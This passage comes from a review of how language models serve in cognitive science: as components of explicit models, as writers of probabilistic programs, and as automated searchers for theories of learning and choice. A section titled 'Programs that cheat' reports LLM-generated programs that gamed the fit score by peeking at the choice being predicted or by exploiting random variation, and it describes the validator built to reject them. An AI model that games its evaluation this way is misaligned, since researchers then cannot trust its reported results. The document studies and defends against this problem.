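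A harder problem is that the researchers fitted one model to all the participants. As with Centaur, some of hybrid 3's advantage may therefore come from adjusting to each person based on their earlier choices, which the explicit model could not do. Eckstein and colleagues report further analyses that rule this out as the whole explanation. For example, the steepness of the curve varied within each person's session and predicted that person's response times, which were not used to fit the model. They accept that differences between people may still explain some of their results.

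The labels can also mislead. Hybrid 3 still has a number called the value of each option, but it is no longer a running average of the rewards the option has given. A neuroscientist looking for "value" in the brain would need to look for a different quantity under each model.

### A language model inside an explicit procedure

Learning from rewards is simple enough for researchers to list the inputs, an action and a number of points, in advance. Describing an object so that a listener can pick it out is much more open-ended. In 1995, Robert Dale and Ehud Reiter proposed an explicit procedure for this, the incremental algorithm. It considers attributes in a fixed order, such as colour and then size, and adds each one that is true of the target and rules out at least one remaining alternative. It stops when no alternatives remain.

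Suppose the target is a large blue mug, and the other objects are a small red mug and a small blue mug. "Blue" rules out the red mug, and "large" rules out the small blue one, so the algorithm produces "the large blue mug". "The large mug" would have been enough, but the algorithm never goes back to remove a word. People also often mention colours they don't need to, which is a point in the algorithm's favour as a model of human speakers.

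To use the algorithm, a researcher has to supply the order of the attributes, every object's attributes, a way to build phrases, and the meaning of every phrase. Tsvilodub, Franke and Carcassi (2024), in *Cognitive Modeling with Scaffolded LLMs*, gave most of this work to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. Their program has three kinds of component:

- A proposer, which is the language model with a prompt to write four or eight sentences, each giving one detail of the target.
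- An evaluator, which is the same language model with a prompt to judge whether a sentence is true of a given scene.
- A selector, which is ordinary code that scores each sentence and decides what happens next.

The score is called contrastivity:

contrastivity = 1 − (number of alternatives the sentence is true of / number of alternatives)

Suppose the target is a room with a purple floor, a green wall and a small red block. There are four other rooms, each with a small block.

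| Sentence | Room 1: purple floor, green wall, blue block | Room 2: yellow floor, green wall, red block | Room 3: yellow floor, green wall, blue block | Room 4: purple floor, white wall, blue block | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The block is small | True | True | True | True | 0 |
| The wall is green | True | True | True | False | 0.25 |
| The floor is purple | True | False | False | True | 0.5 |
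| The block is red | False | True | False | False | 0.75 |

No sentence scores 1, so the selector sends the best one, "The block is red", back to the proposer for another detail. If the proposer adds the green wall, the sentence is still true of room 2 and the score stays at 0.75. If it adds the purple floor instead, the sentence is true only of the target, and the program returns it. The program runs for up to five rounds.

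Tsvilodub and colleagues ran 100 games for each version of the program, with one, four or eight alternatives. They compared the full program with a single-pass version, which wrote ten descriptions at once and picked the best, and with GPT-3.5 alone, which saw all the scenes and a worked example. With one alternative, the full program and GPT-3.5 alone both scored close to the maximum, but with four or eight, the full program did better. The single-pass version did worst throughout, and its scores fell as the number of alternatives rose. Going back to add details therefore seems to matter more than having separate components.

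None of this compares the program with people. Contrastivity measures whether a description picks out its target, and a description that listed every detail of the room would also score 1. The program stays brief mainly because the prompt asks for one detail at a time, a constraint the researchers included to imitate the effort of speaking. They call their approach cognitively plausible, but testing that would require checking whether people mention the same details in the same order. Dale and Reiter's algorithm included the order as an explicit hypothesis. In the new version, the order depends on what GPT-3.5 proposes, so the program covers more situations but is a less definite hypothesis about speakers.

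### Testing a component from outside

Researchers can test each component separately, even when they can't see how it works. Tsvilodub and colleagues gave the evaluator 51 test items, mostly from standard collections of sentence pairs, and it judged 82% of them correctly. They read its written reasoning and found that it sometimes answered a slightly different question from the one in the prompt. They could then reword the prompt, but they couldn't find and correct the fault in the network.

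Errors in one component also affect the next. If the evaluator wrongly judged that "The block is red" was false of room 2, the sentence would score 1. The selector would follow its rule correctly, the program would stop, and the listener would have two rooms to choose from. In the example above, the evaluator makes 16 judgments about the other rooms in the first round alone. At 82% accuracy with independent errors, it would get all 16 right only about 4% of the time. The program did much better than this suggests, so the evaluator was probably more accurate on these simple rooms than on the test items.

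Replacing the evaluator with ordinary code would show exactly how much the evaluator's errors matter here, because code could judge such simple rooms perfectly. But people would have to judge descriptions of real photographs.

### A new program for each situation

Tsvilodub and colleagues wrote one procedure and used it for every game. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people build a small mental model of each new situation and then reason within it. In the paper's hybrid, a language model writes the mental model as a probabilistic program, which uses random draws to represent what is uncertain.

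Suppose Sam beats Kay in a canoe race, and someone wants to know whether Sam is strong. A program might make each athlete strong or weak with equal probability, give strong athletes a speed of 2 and weak ones a speed of 1, and settle ties with a coin toss. The computer runs the program many times and keeps only the runs in which Sam wins. Sam is strong in 75% of those runs.

Suppose Kay hardly slept the night before. The first program doesn't represent sleep, so this can't affect its answer. A new program might account for it by halving Kay's speed. Sam could then win fairly easily even if weak, so Sam is strong in only 57% of the runs where Sam wins.

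The study used Llama 3.1 70B, the language model from which Binz and colleagues made Centaur. It first translates the observations and questions into code. It then writes relevant background knowledge in English, such as "stronger athletes tend to row faster", and lists which variables depend on which. Finally, it turns all this into a program. At most of these steps, it produces several candidates, scores them, and keeps the best one. Ordinary software then runs the program to get the answers.

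Wong and colleagues compared these answers with people's in three experiments about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Participants read the results of several matches and judged how strong the athletes were, how hard they had tried (or how well they had shot), and who would win next. In the first experiment, 78 people read a full explanation of how the sport worked, while in the second, 80 people read only a brief one. In the third, another 20 people made up new facts that would change their predictions, such as an injury or an energy drink, and 20 judges took these facts into account.

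In general, the programs' answers matched people's average judgments about as closely as one half of the participants matched the other half. Llama did worse when it answered the questions itself, with or without step-by-step reasoning. The gap was largest in the third experiment, where no hand-built model could be used because its author would have had to anticipate the energy drink. In biathlon, however, Llama alone did about as well as the programs. Wong and colleagues noticed that Llama tended to overreact to surprising results. After a fast athlete lost one race to a slow one, it sometimes reversed its judgments of the two despite all the earlier results.

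The comparison gave the programs some advantages. Before writing a program for one sport, Llama received example programs for the other two, and the researchers had deliberately given canoe racing almost the same structure as tug-of-war. Llama received no such examples when it answered alone, so some of the programs' success may come from the examples rather than the method of reasoning. The programs often followed the examples too closely, and they mishandled facts about time, such as an injury that affects only later matches, until the researchers supplied code for the order of events. The third experiment was also small, and people's answers varied considerably.

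When a program goes wrong, though, a researcher can read it. One program multiplies an athlete's pulling strength by 1.3 for an energy drink, and another multiplies it by 0.7 for a pulled muscle. A researcher can ask people how much difference they think an energy drink makes, change the number and run the program again. Nobody can yet do this with the same assumption inside Llama.

### The case for language models as components

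In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) makes a general case for models of this kind. Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT who co-authored the work by Wong and colleagues, points out that infants and animals reason about the world without language. He thinks people start with an ability to build models of the world and make good guesses from them, and that language then greatly extends this ability. On this view, a language model should represent what language does for thought, such as bringing relevant knowledge to mind, and another part of the system should do the reasoning.

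In one of his examples, a table holds stacks of red and yellow blocks, and people judge whether more red or yellow blocks would fall if someone bumped the table. An earlier model answered such questions from pictures by simulating the physics, and its answers were close to people's. Tenenbaum and colleagues later gave people only a description in words, such as "a tall stack of red blocks", and had a language model translate it into code for a simulation. The simulations predicted people's judgments almost as well as the earlier model had with pictures. By contrast, a study published in January 2025 found that language models trained on images matched people poorly on similar questions, including whether a tower of blocks would stay up.

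Tenenbaum also cites the uneven abilities of language models in 2024 and 2025, some of which did very well in hard mathematics contests but badly at much easier tasks. This argument has weakened as language models have become better at reasoning. But the claim that people build small models doesn't depend on it, because a language model could reason perfectly without building that kind of model.

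He concedes that nobody knows whether the brain works this way. In every field where probabilistic programs predict people's judgments very well, scientists wrote at least part of the code. A full theory would have to explain how people acquire such code. Language models can write it, but only because they learned from a great deal of text and code that people wrote.

The flexibility of these programs also makes the theory harder to refute. Wong and colleagues claim that people reason roughly as probability theory requires, within whatever model they have built. If people's answers don't match the program's, that claim may be wrong, or the language model may have written a different program from the one in people's heads. Supporters of surprisal theory can likewise blame the language model instead of the theory when it mispredicts reading times.

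A related problem is that Wong and colleagues' programs varied less than people did. As a possible remedy, they suggest giving the language model reports from participants about what they were thinking. Researchers could go further and use those reports to finalize each participant's program before looking at that person's judgments. If someone said that only strength and sleep mattered, the program would contain only those two factors. A mismatch between the program and the judgments would then be harder to blame on the language model, although people may leave out factors that influenced them.

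## Can language models write explicit cognitive models?

Wong and colleagues had a language model write a new program for each situation, to represent the mental model a person might build. Other researchers ask a language model to write the theory itself, as one short program meant to describe how everyone in an experiment learns or chooses. They can then fit the program's parameters to each person and question its assumptions without the language model, as they would with the Rescorla-Wagner learner.

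### Propose, fit, score, revise

Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models*, built a system of this kind called GeCCo. They divided the participants in each experiment into three groups, then ran a loop of four steps ten times:

1. A language model reads a description of the task, some choices by the first group and a simple example program. It writes three new programs, each of which gives the probability of a person's choices.
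2. Ordinary software finds the parameter values that best fit the second group's choices.
3. The software scores each program by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), on which lower is better.
4. The next prompt includes the best program so far and a list of the parameters already tried, and asks for different ideas.

Finally, the researchers scored the best program on the third group. The table compares that program with the best published model for each task.

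| Task | Published model | GeCCo's program |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between products rated by experts | 52.0 | 39.4 |
| Choosing between two slot machines | 85.2 | 78.0 |
| Two-step task | 437.4 | 432.5 |
| Learning the right response to three or six items | 275.2 | 267.3 |

The difference on the two-step task was not significant. Binz and colleagues had studied the product task with Centaur. The published model has a separate weight for each of the four experts, while GeCCo's program uses one parameter to set how steeply the weights fall from the most reliable expert to the least. With 96 choices per person, BIC adds a penalty of about 4.6 points per parameter, so using three fewer parameters lowers the penalty by about 14 points. GeCCo's program therefore seems to describe the choices about as well as the published model, but with fewer parameters.

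The feedback loop contributed to these results. When Rmus and colleagues removed parts of the prompt, leaving out the feedback did the most harm, raising BIC by about 17 points. Leaving out the participants' choices raised it by about 13, and leaving out the example program by about 9.

*Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) used an evolutionary search instead. The system keeps a population of programs, and a language model edits the more successful ones to produce the next generation. For each of three species learning from rewards, it found programs that predicted choices better than the best existing cognitive models.

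### A discovered program, line by line

In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) added further checks to an evolutionary search and called the method DisCo. In one of their tasks, 386 people each made 90 choices among three options. One option paid out 80% of the time and the others 20%, and the best option changed every 15 choices.

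DisCo started from a model that researchers had written, which has one learning rate for outcomes that are better than expected and another for outcomes that are worse. Options the person doesn't choose keep their values. The search replaced it with this program, shown here in words:

| Step | What it implies about people |
|---|---|
| Set the value of every option to 0 | They start out expecting no reward |
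| Choose each option with a probability that rises with sensitivity × value | They usually pick the option they value most, but not always |
| Prediction error = reward − value of the chosen option | They compare what they got with what they expected |
| Add learning rate × prediction error to the chosen option's value | They learn equally fast from good and bad surprises |
| Multiply the value of every other option by (1 − forgetting rate) | They gradually forget the options they don't choose, and come to expect nothing from them |

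Both models have three parameters, but the human-made model explains differences between people by how strongly they react to disappointment, and the new program by how fast they forget. With a forgetting rate of 0.2, the new program lowers an option's value from 0.6 to 0.31 over three plays on other options, while the human-made model keeps it at 0.6. Kwon and colleagues therefore make a new prediction that when an option becomes the best one, people should take longer to switch to it if they have not chosen it for a long time. They do not report testing this prediction.

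The best of five runs scored 70.3 on new participants, compared with 76.1 for the human-made model. But this is weak evidence for forgetting, because when DisCo ran from a blank starting point, it found a Rescorla-Wagner learner with one learning rate and no forgetting that scored about 70.6. Most of the improvement therefore came from dropping the second learning rate. Forgetting improved the fit by only about enough to offset the penalty for its extra parameter.

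Even that small improvement may not be due to forgetting. When Rmus and colleagues tested GeCCo on choices by a simulated learner that tended to repeat its choices, the language model instead wrote a program in which values decay. The two mechanisms are easy to confuse because lowering the value of options a person didn't choose also makes the person more likely to repeat the last choice.

### Programs that cheat

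A search that rewards low scores will also find programs that get them illegitimately. One program in DisCo's search raised the value of the action the person was about to take, then "predicted" that action. Another used random numbers to calculate its probabilities, so its score changed between runs and the search could keep it because one run happened to score low.

DisCo's Validator component rejects such programs before scoring them. It runs each program twice to check that the answers match, and alters later data to check that earlier predictions stay the same. It also rejects any program that uses the current choice to predict that same choice.

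Kwon and colleagues tested the Validator on the two-step task by removing it. They also removed the Cleaner, which prunes redundant parameters. When the starting point was a model-free learner, the average score was 221 with both components and 158 with neither, and one run without them reached 37. Guessing on the 200 scored choices would give about 277, so a score of 37 means that the program typically gave the person's actual choice a probability above 0.9, though nobody's choices in this task are that predictable. Up to 18% of the accepted programs used random numbers when the Validator was off, and none did when it was on.

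GeCCo has no such check. Kwon and colleagues ran it with the same language model and number of candidates as DisCo. On each of three tasks, its final program was valid in only three of five runs. Some of the invalid programs used the choices they were meant to predict, and others calculated the likelihood incorrectly.

Kwon and colleagues also argue that the Validator helps the search find psychologically meaningful parameters. In every run that used it and started from a mixture of model-free and model-based learning, the weight on model-based planning was lower in older people and higher in people with higher IQs, as earlier studies had found. But the correlations were small (0.12 to 0.23 in absolute value), and they also appeared in most runs without the Validator. The planning weight was already part of the human-made model that the search started from.

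### Valid programs that make strange claims

The Validator cannot check whether a program makes psychological sense. On the two-step task, where lower scores are better, the best program that DisCo wrote from a blank start scored well below the human-made models. It stores two numbers, labelled as the values of the second-stage actions. In the spaceship version, these are the values of "the first alien" and "the second alien", and the program doesn't distinguish between the aliens on different planets. It then uses the first alien's number as the value of the first planet. This looks like a programming mistake, and a psychologist seems unlikely to propose it as a theory. The program is short and has helpful comments, but a reader has to trace where each number goes to notice the problem.

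A change to a model of memory is just as easy to miss. Participants saw a list of words and were later shown old and new words and asked whether each had been on the list. In the standard model, a word produces a feeling of familiarity, and the person says "yes" if the feeling exceeds a criterion. A criterion of 0 is neutral, a positive one means the person is cautious, and a negative one means they say "yes" readily. DisCo's program passes the criterion through a curve that keeps it between 0 and 1. Kwon and colleagues describe this as limiting the criterion's influence at the extremes, but it also rules out negative values, so the program can't represent someone who says "yes" to 80% of the old words and 40% of the new ones.

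DisCo's memory programs still beat the human-made model when the researchers fitted them to the first half of each person's answers and scored them on the second half (56 against 62, where lower is better). When the researchers used all the answers for both fitting and scoring, the human-made model won (84 against 90). The researchers therefore couldn't detect the missing group of people from a good score, and the ranking depended on how they calculated the score.

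### Shortening the programs

The programs that predict best are often too long to understand. Members of Castro's team measured this on five datasets from people, monkeys, rats and flies in a later paper, *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026). They used the number of variables and operations in each program to estimate how much effort a programmer would need to understand it. Their best-fitting programs predicted choices about as well as neural networks, but were on average almost 13 times as complex as the human-made models.

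Kasenberg and colleagues then ran a second search for simpler programs, with a limit on how much accuracy they could lose. When a program had to keep at least half of the improvement over the human-made model, the search cut its complexity by about 90%, making it simpler than the human-made model. The researchers found these programs easy to understand, but they often couldn't fully understand programs that had to keep 90% of the improvement. In all, 54 of the 58 programs they tested still predicted significantly better than the human-made models, so simplification is probably the most successful remedy so far. Researchers still have to trade accuracy for understanding, but they can choose how much accuracy to give up.

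A careful reader can misinterpret even a simplified program. In the four-option task that Eckstein and colleagues had modelled, the programs seemed to update the chosen option's value gradually, as the Rescorla-Wagner rule does. But when Kasenberg and colleagues removed parts of the code to see which mattered, they found that the latest reward could replace the old value. The values of the other options drifted towards the recent average reward.

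This makes the unusual prediction that a larger earlier reward from an option can make a person more likely to switch away from it. Suppose an option paid 80 points two plays ago and 50 just now. Its value is now 50, regardless of the earlier reward. But the 80 raised the average, and with it the values of the other options, so the person should be more likely to switch than if the earlier reward had been 20. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts the opposite. Kasenberg and colleagues looked for this pattern in the existing data and found it.

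The monkey data challenged a more general assumption, that novelty adds a bonus to a picture's expected reward. In earlier models that assumed this, a new picture's appeal faded at the same rate as any other reward expectation. Eight of nine discovered programs tracked novelty separately, which accounted better for how strongly the monkeys preferred new pictures at first. If novelty and reward are separate, researchers should be able to find separate brain signals for them.

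### Equations from a trained network

Researchers can also search for explicit models without a language model. *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* introduces SPICE, a method that first trains recurrent neural networks to predict people's behaviour. It then searches for short equations that describe how the networks' internal variables change.

Suppose a network carries one value for each slot machine. A researcher can record that value before and after thousands of plays and try to predict the new value from a list of candidate terms, such as the old value, the reward, the square of the old value, and the old value times the reward. A sparse method pushes most of the coefficients to zero. If it leaves

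new value = 0.8 × old value + 0.2 × reward

then the network has learned the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate of 0.2.

The equations come from the data rather than from a language model's knowledge of psychology, so they are less likely to repeat published theories. But the method can find only equations built from its list of terms. A language model can propose a mechanism that nobody put on a list, such as a separate memory for novelty, but its proposals reflect its training data. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the main trade-off between the two approaches and suggests combining them.

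### Letting the system run the experiments

All of these systems worked with existing data. In 2026, two groups built systems that also design experiments, recruit participants online and revise their theories in response to the results.

*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called AutoCog. It starts with two rival theories of how people choose between products rated by experts. Language-model agents design an experiment for which the theories predict different choices, collect people's choices, work out why the worse theory failed and write a replacement. The system judges each theory by the choices the theory generates on its own.

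In one run, experts gave each product a rating such as 4 out of 5. After five rounds and ten experiments, the typical error fell from about 37 percentage points for the two starting theories to about 13 for the two final ones. In the theory the researchers preferred, each extra rating point matters less than the one before. If a rating's subjective value is its square root, going from 0 to 1 adds 1, while going from 4 to 5 adds 0.24.

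The researchers then preregistered three predictions and tested them on new participants. When the new theory and an older one predicted different choices, people more often made the choice the new theory predicted. When one product had a one-point advantage at the low end of the scale and the other had a one-point advantage at the high end, people chose the first 58% of the time. The third prediction was that a given difference between two products would matter less if all the ratings were higher. People chose the target product 77% of the time at low ratings and 75% at high ones, a small difference that was significant only on a one-sided test.

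This is much stronger evidence than a good fit to old data. But AutoCog's other final theory had fitted the ten experiments equally well. In that theory, people treat any rating that reaches some threshold as good and any other as bad. The researchers set it aside because over half of its predictions were close to 50%, and they didn't include it among the rivals in the follow-up. A person with a threshold of 1 would also prefer an advantage of 1 over 0 to one of 5 over 4, and would stop noticing differences when all the ratings were high. The follow-up therefore counts against the older theories, but doesn't show that people's valuations follow a curve.

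*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the other system, Auto-Psych, which was run on live participants in two areas of psychology and on existing data in a third. In one of the first two areas, 359 people judged which of two coin-flip sequences looked more random. The system chose pairs of sequences that would best distinguish between its current models. After each experiment, one agent looked for differences between the best model's simulated data and people's judgments, and another wrote new models to correct them.

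Auto-Psych found models that predicted people better than leading published ones in all three areas, but its models were again more complex. The winning model of randomness has 17 parameters for the whole group and six more for each person, while the most complex published model has seven in total. Prystawski and colleagues removed the winning model's mechanisms one at a time and found that a few made no difference. At the point where removing more would have noticeably worsened the fit, it still had more parameters than any published model.

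In the second live task, people heard a word such as "glasses" and guessed which of several figures the speaker meant. The researchers tested the best model from each of three runs in a new experiment with 1,108 people. Two of the three predicted significantly better than the best model the system had started with. One of the winning model's rules is that when the word fits three or four figures, listeners prefer the figure with the fewest or the most features. The rule describes a pattern in the choices but doesn't explain it. Prystawski and colleagues concede that such models may fit well, and even be short, without giving psychologists a satisfying explanation.

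### New theories or old ones?

A language model is trained on much of the psychology it is supposed to improve on. Rmus and colleagues checked for signs that their language model had memorised the text of their prompts and found none. This makes it less likely that the language model was trained on the data, but it could still have learned the theories from textbooks and papers.

Artificial data generated by strange rules provide a better test. Jagadish and colleagues gave AutoCog choices from simulated people who followed rules that no psychologist would propose. It recovered some of these rules within five rounds, including always alternating between the options and trusting the least reliable expert. Others, such as choosing whichever product most known strategies would reject, took up to 20 rounds, and even then AutoCog found only theories that produced similar choices, not the rule itself.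 Auto-Psych also recovered invented rules, such as judging a sequence to be more random the more heads it contained. Data can therefore steer a language model away from the theories it usually proposes, but this may take many experiments when the true rule is unfamiliar.

In studies of real people, the discoveries have mostly been new combinations of known ideas. Jagadish and colleagues note that their curve resembles the diminishing sensitivity in prospect theory. In a simpler version of the task, AutoCog found that people exaggerate or flatten differences in the experts' reliability, much as GeCCo and the analysis with Centaur had suggested. The agreement is encouraging, but the three results are not fully independent, because language models trained on much the same literature helped to find them all.

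### Several programs for one behaviour

A search that tries thousands of programs will often find different ones that fit equally well. LeGris and colleagues found such programs for puzzle errors, and AutoCog found them for ratings. Researchers can look for new problems on which two programs disagree, as with children's subtraction bugs, but they have to choose to do so. The follow-up to AutoCog's second run shows how easily a close rival can go untested.

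*Toward an automated science of the mind* proposes requiring programs that agree on every choice to predict brain activity as well. If a program uses a prediction error, some brain signal should rise and fall with it, while a rival program that stores the latest reward directly would predict a different signal. Kasenberg and colleagues also suggest disrupting particular brain regions to see whether people's behaviour changes as the program's does when a researcher disables the corresponding line. They advise treating the programs as hypotheses until someone runs such tests, with no guarantee that any of them matches what the brain does.

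Researchers also don't yet have a reliable way to check that a program does what its description says. AutoCog pairs each program with a written theory and tests whether the program runs and predicts behaviour, but not whether it implements the theory. If the program and the theory differ, a successful prediction supports only the program, but psychologists may remember and cite the theory.
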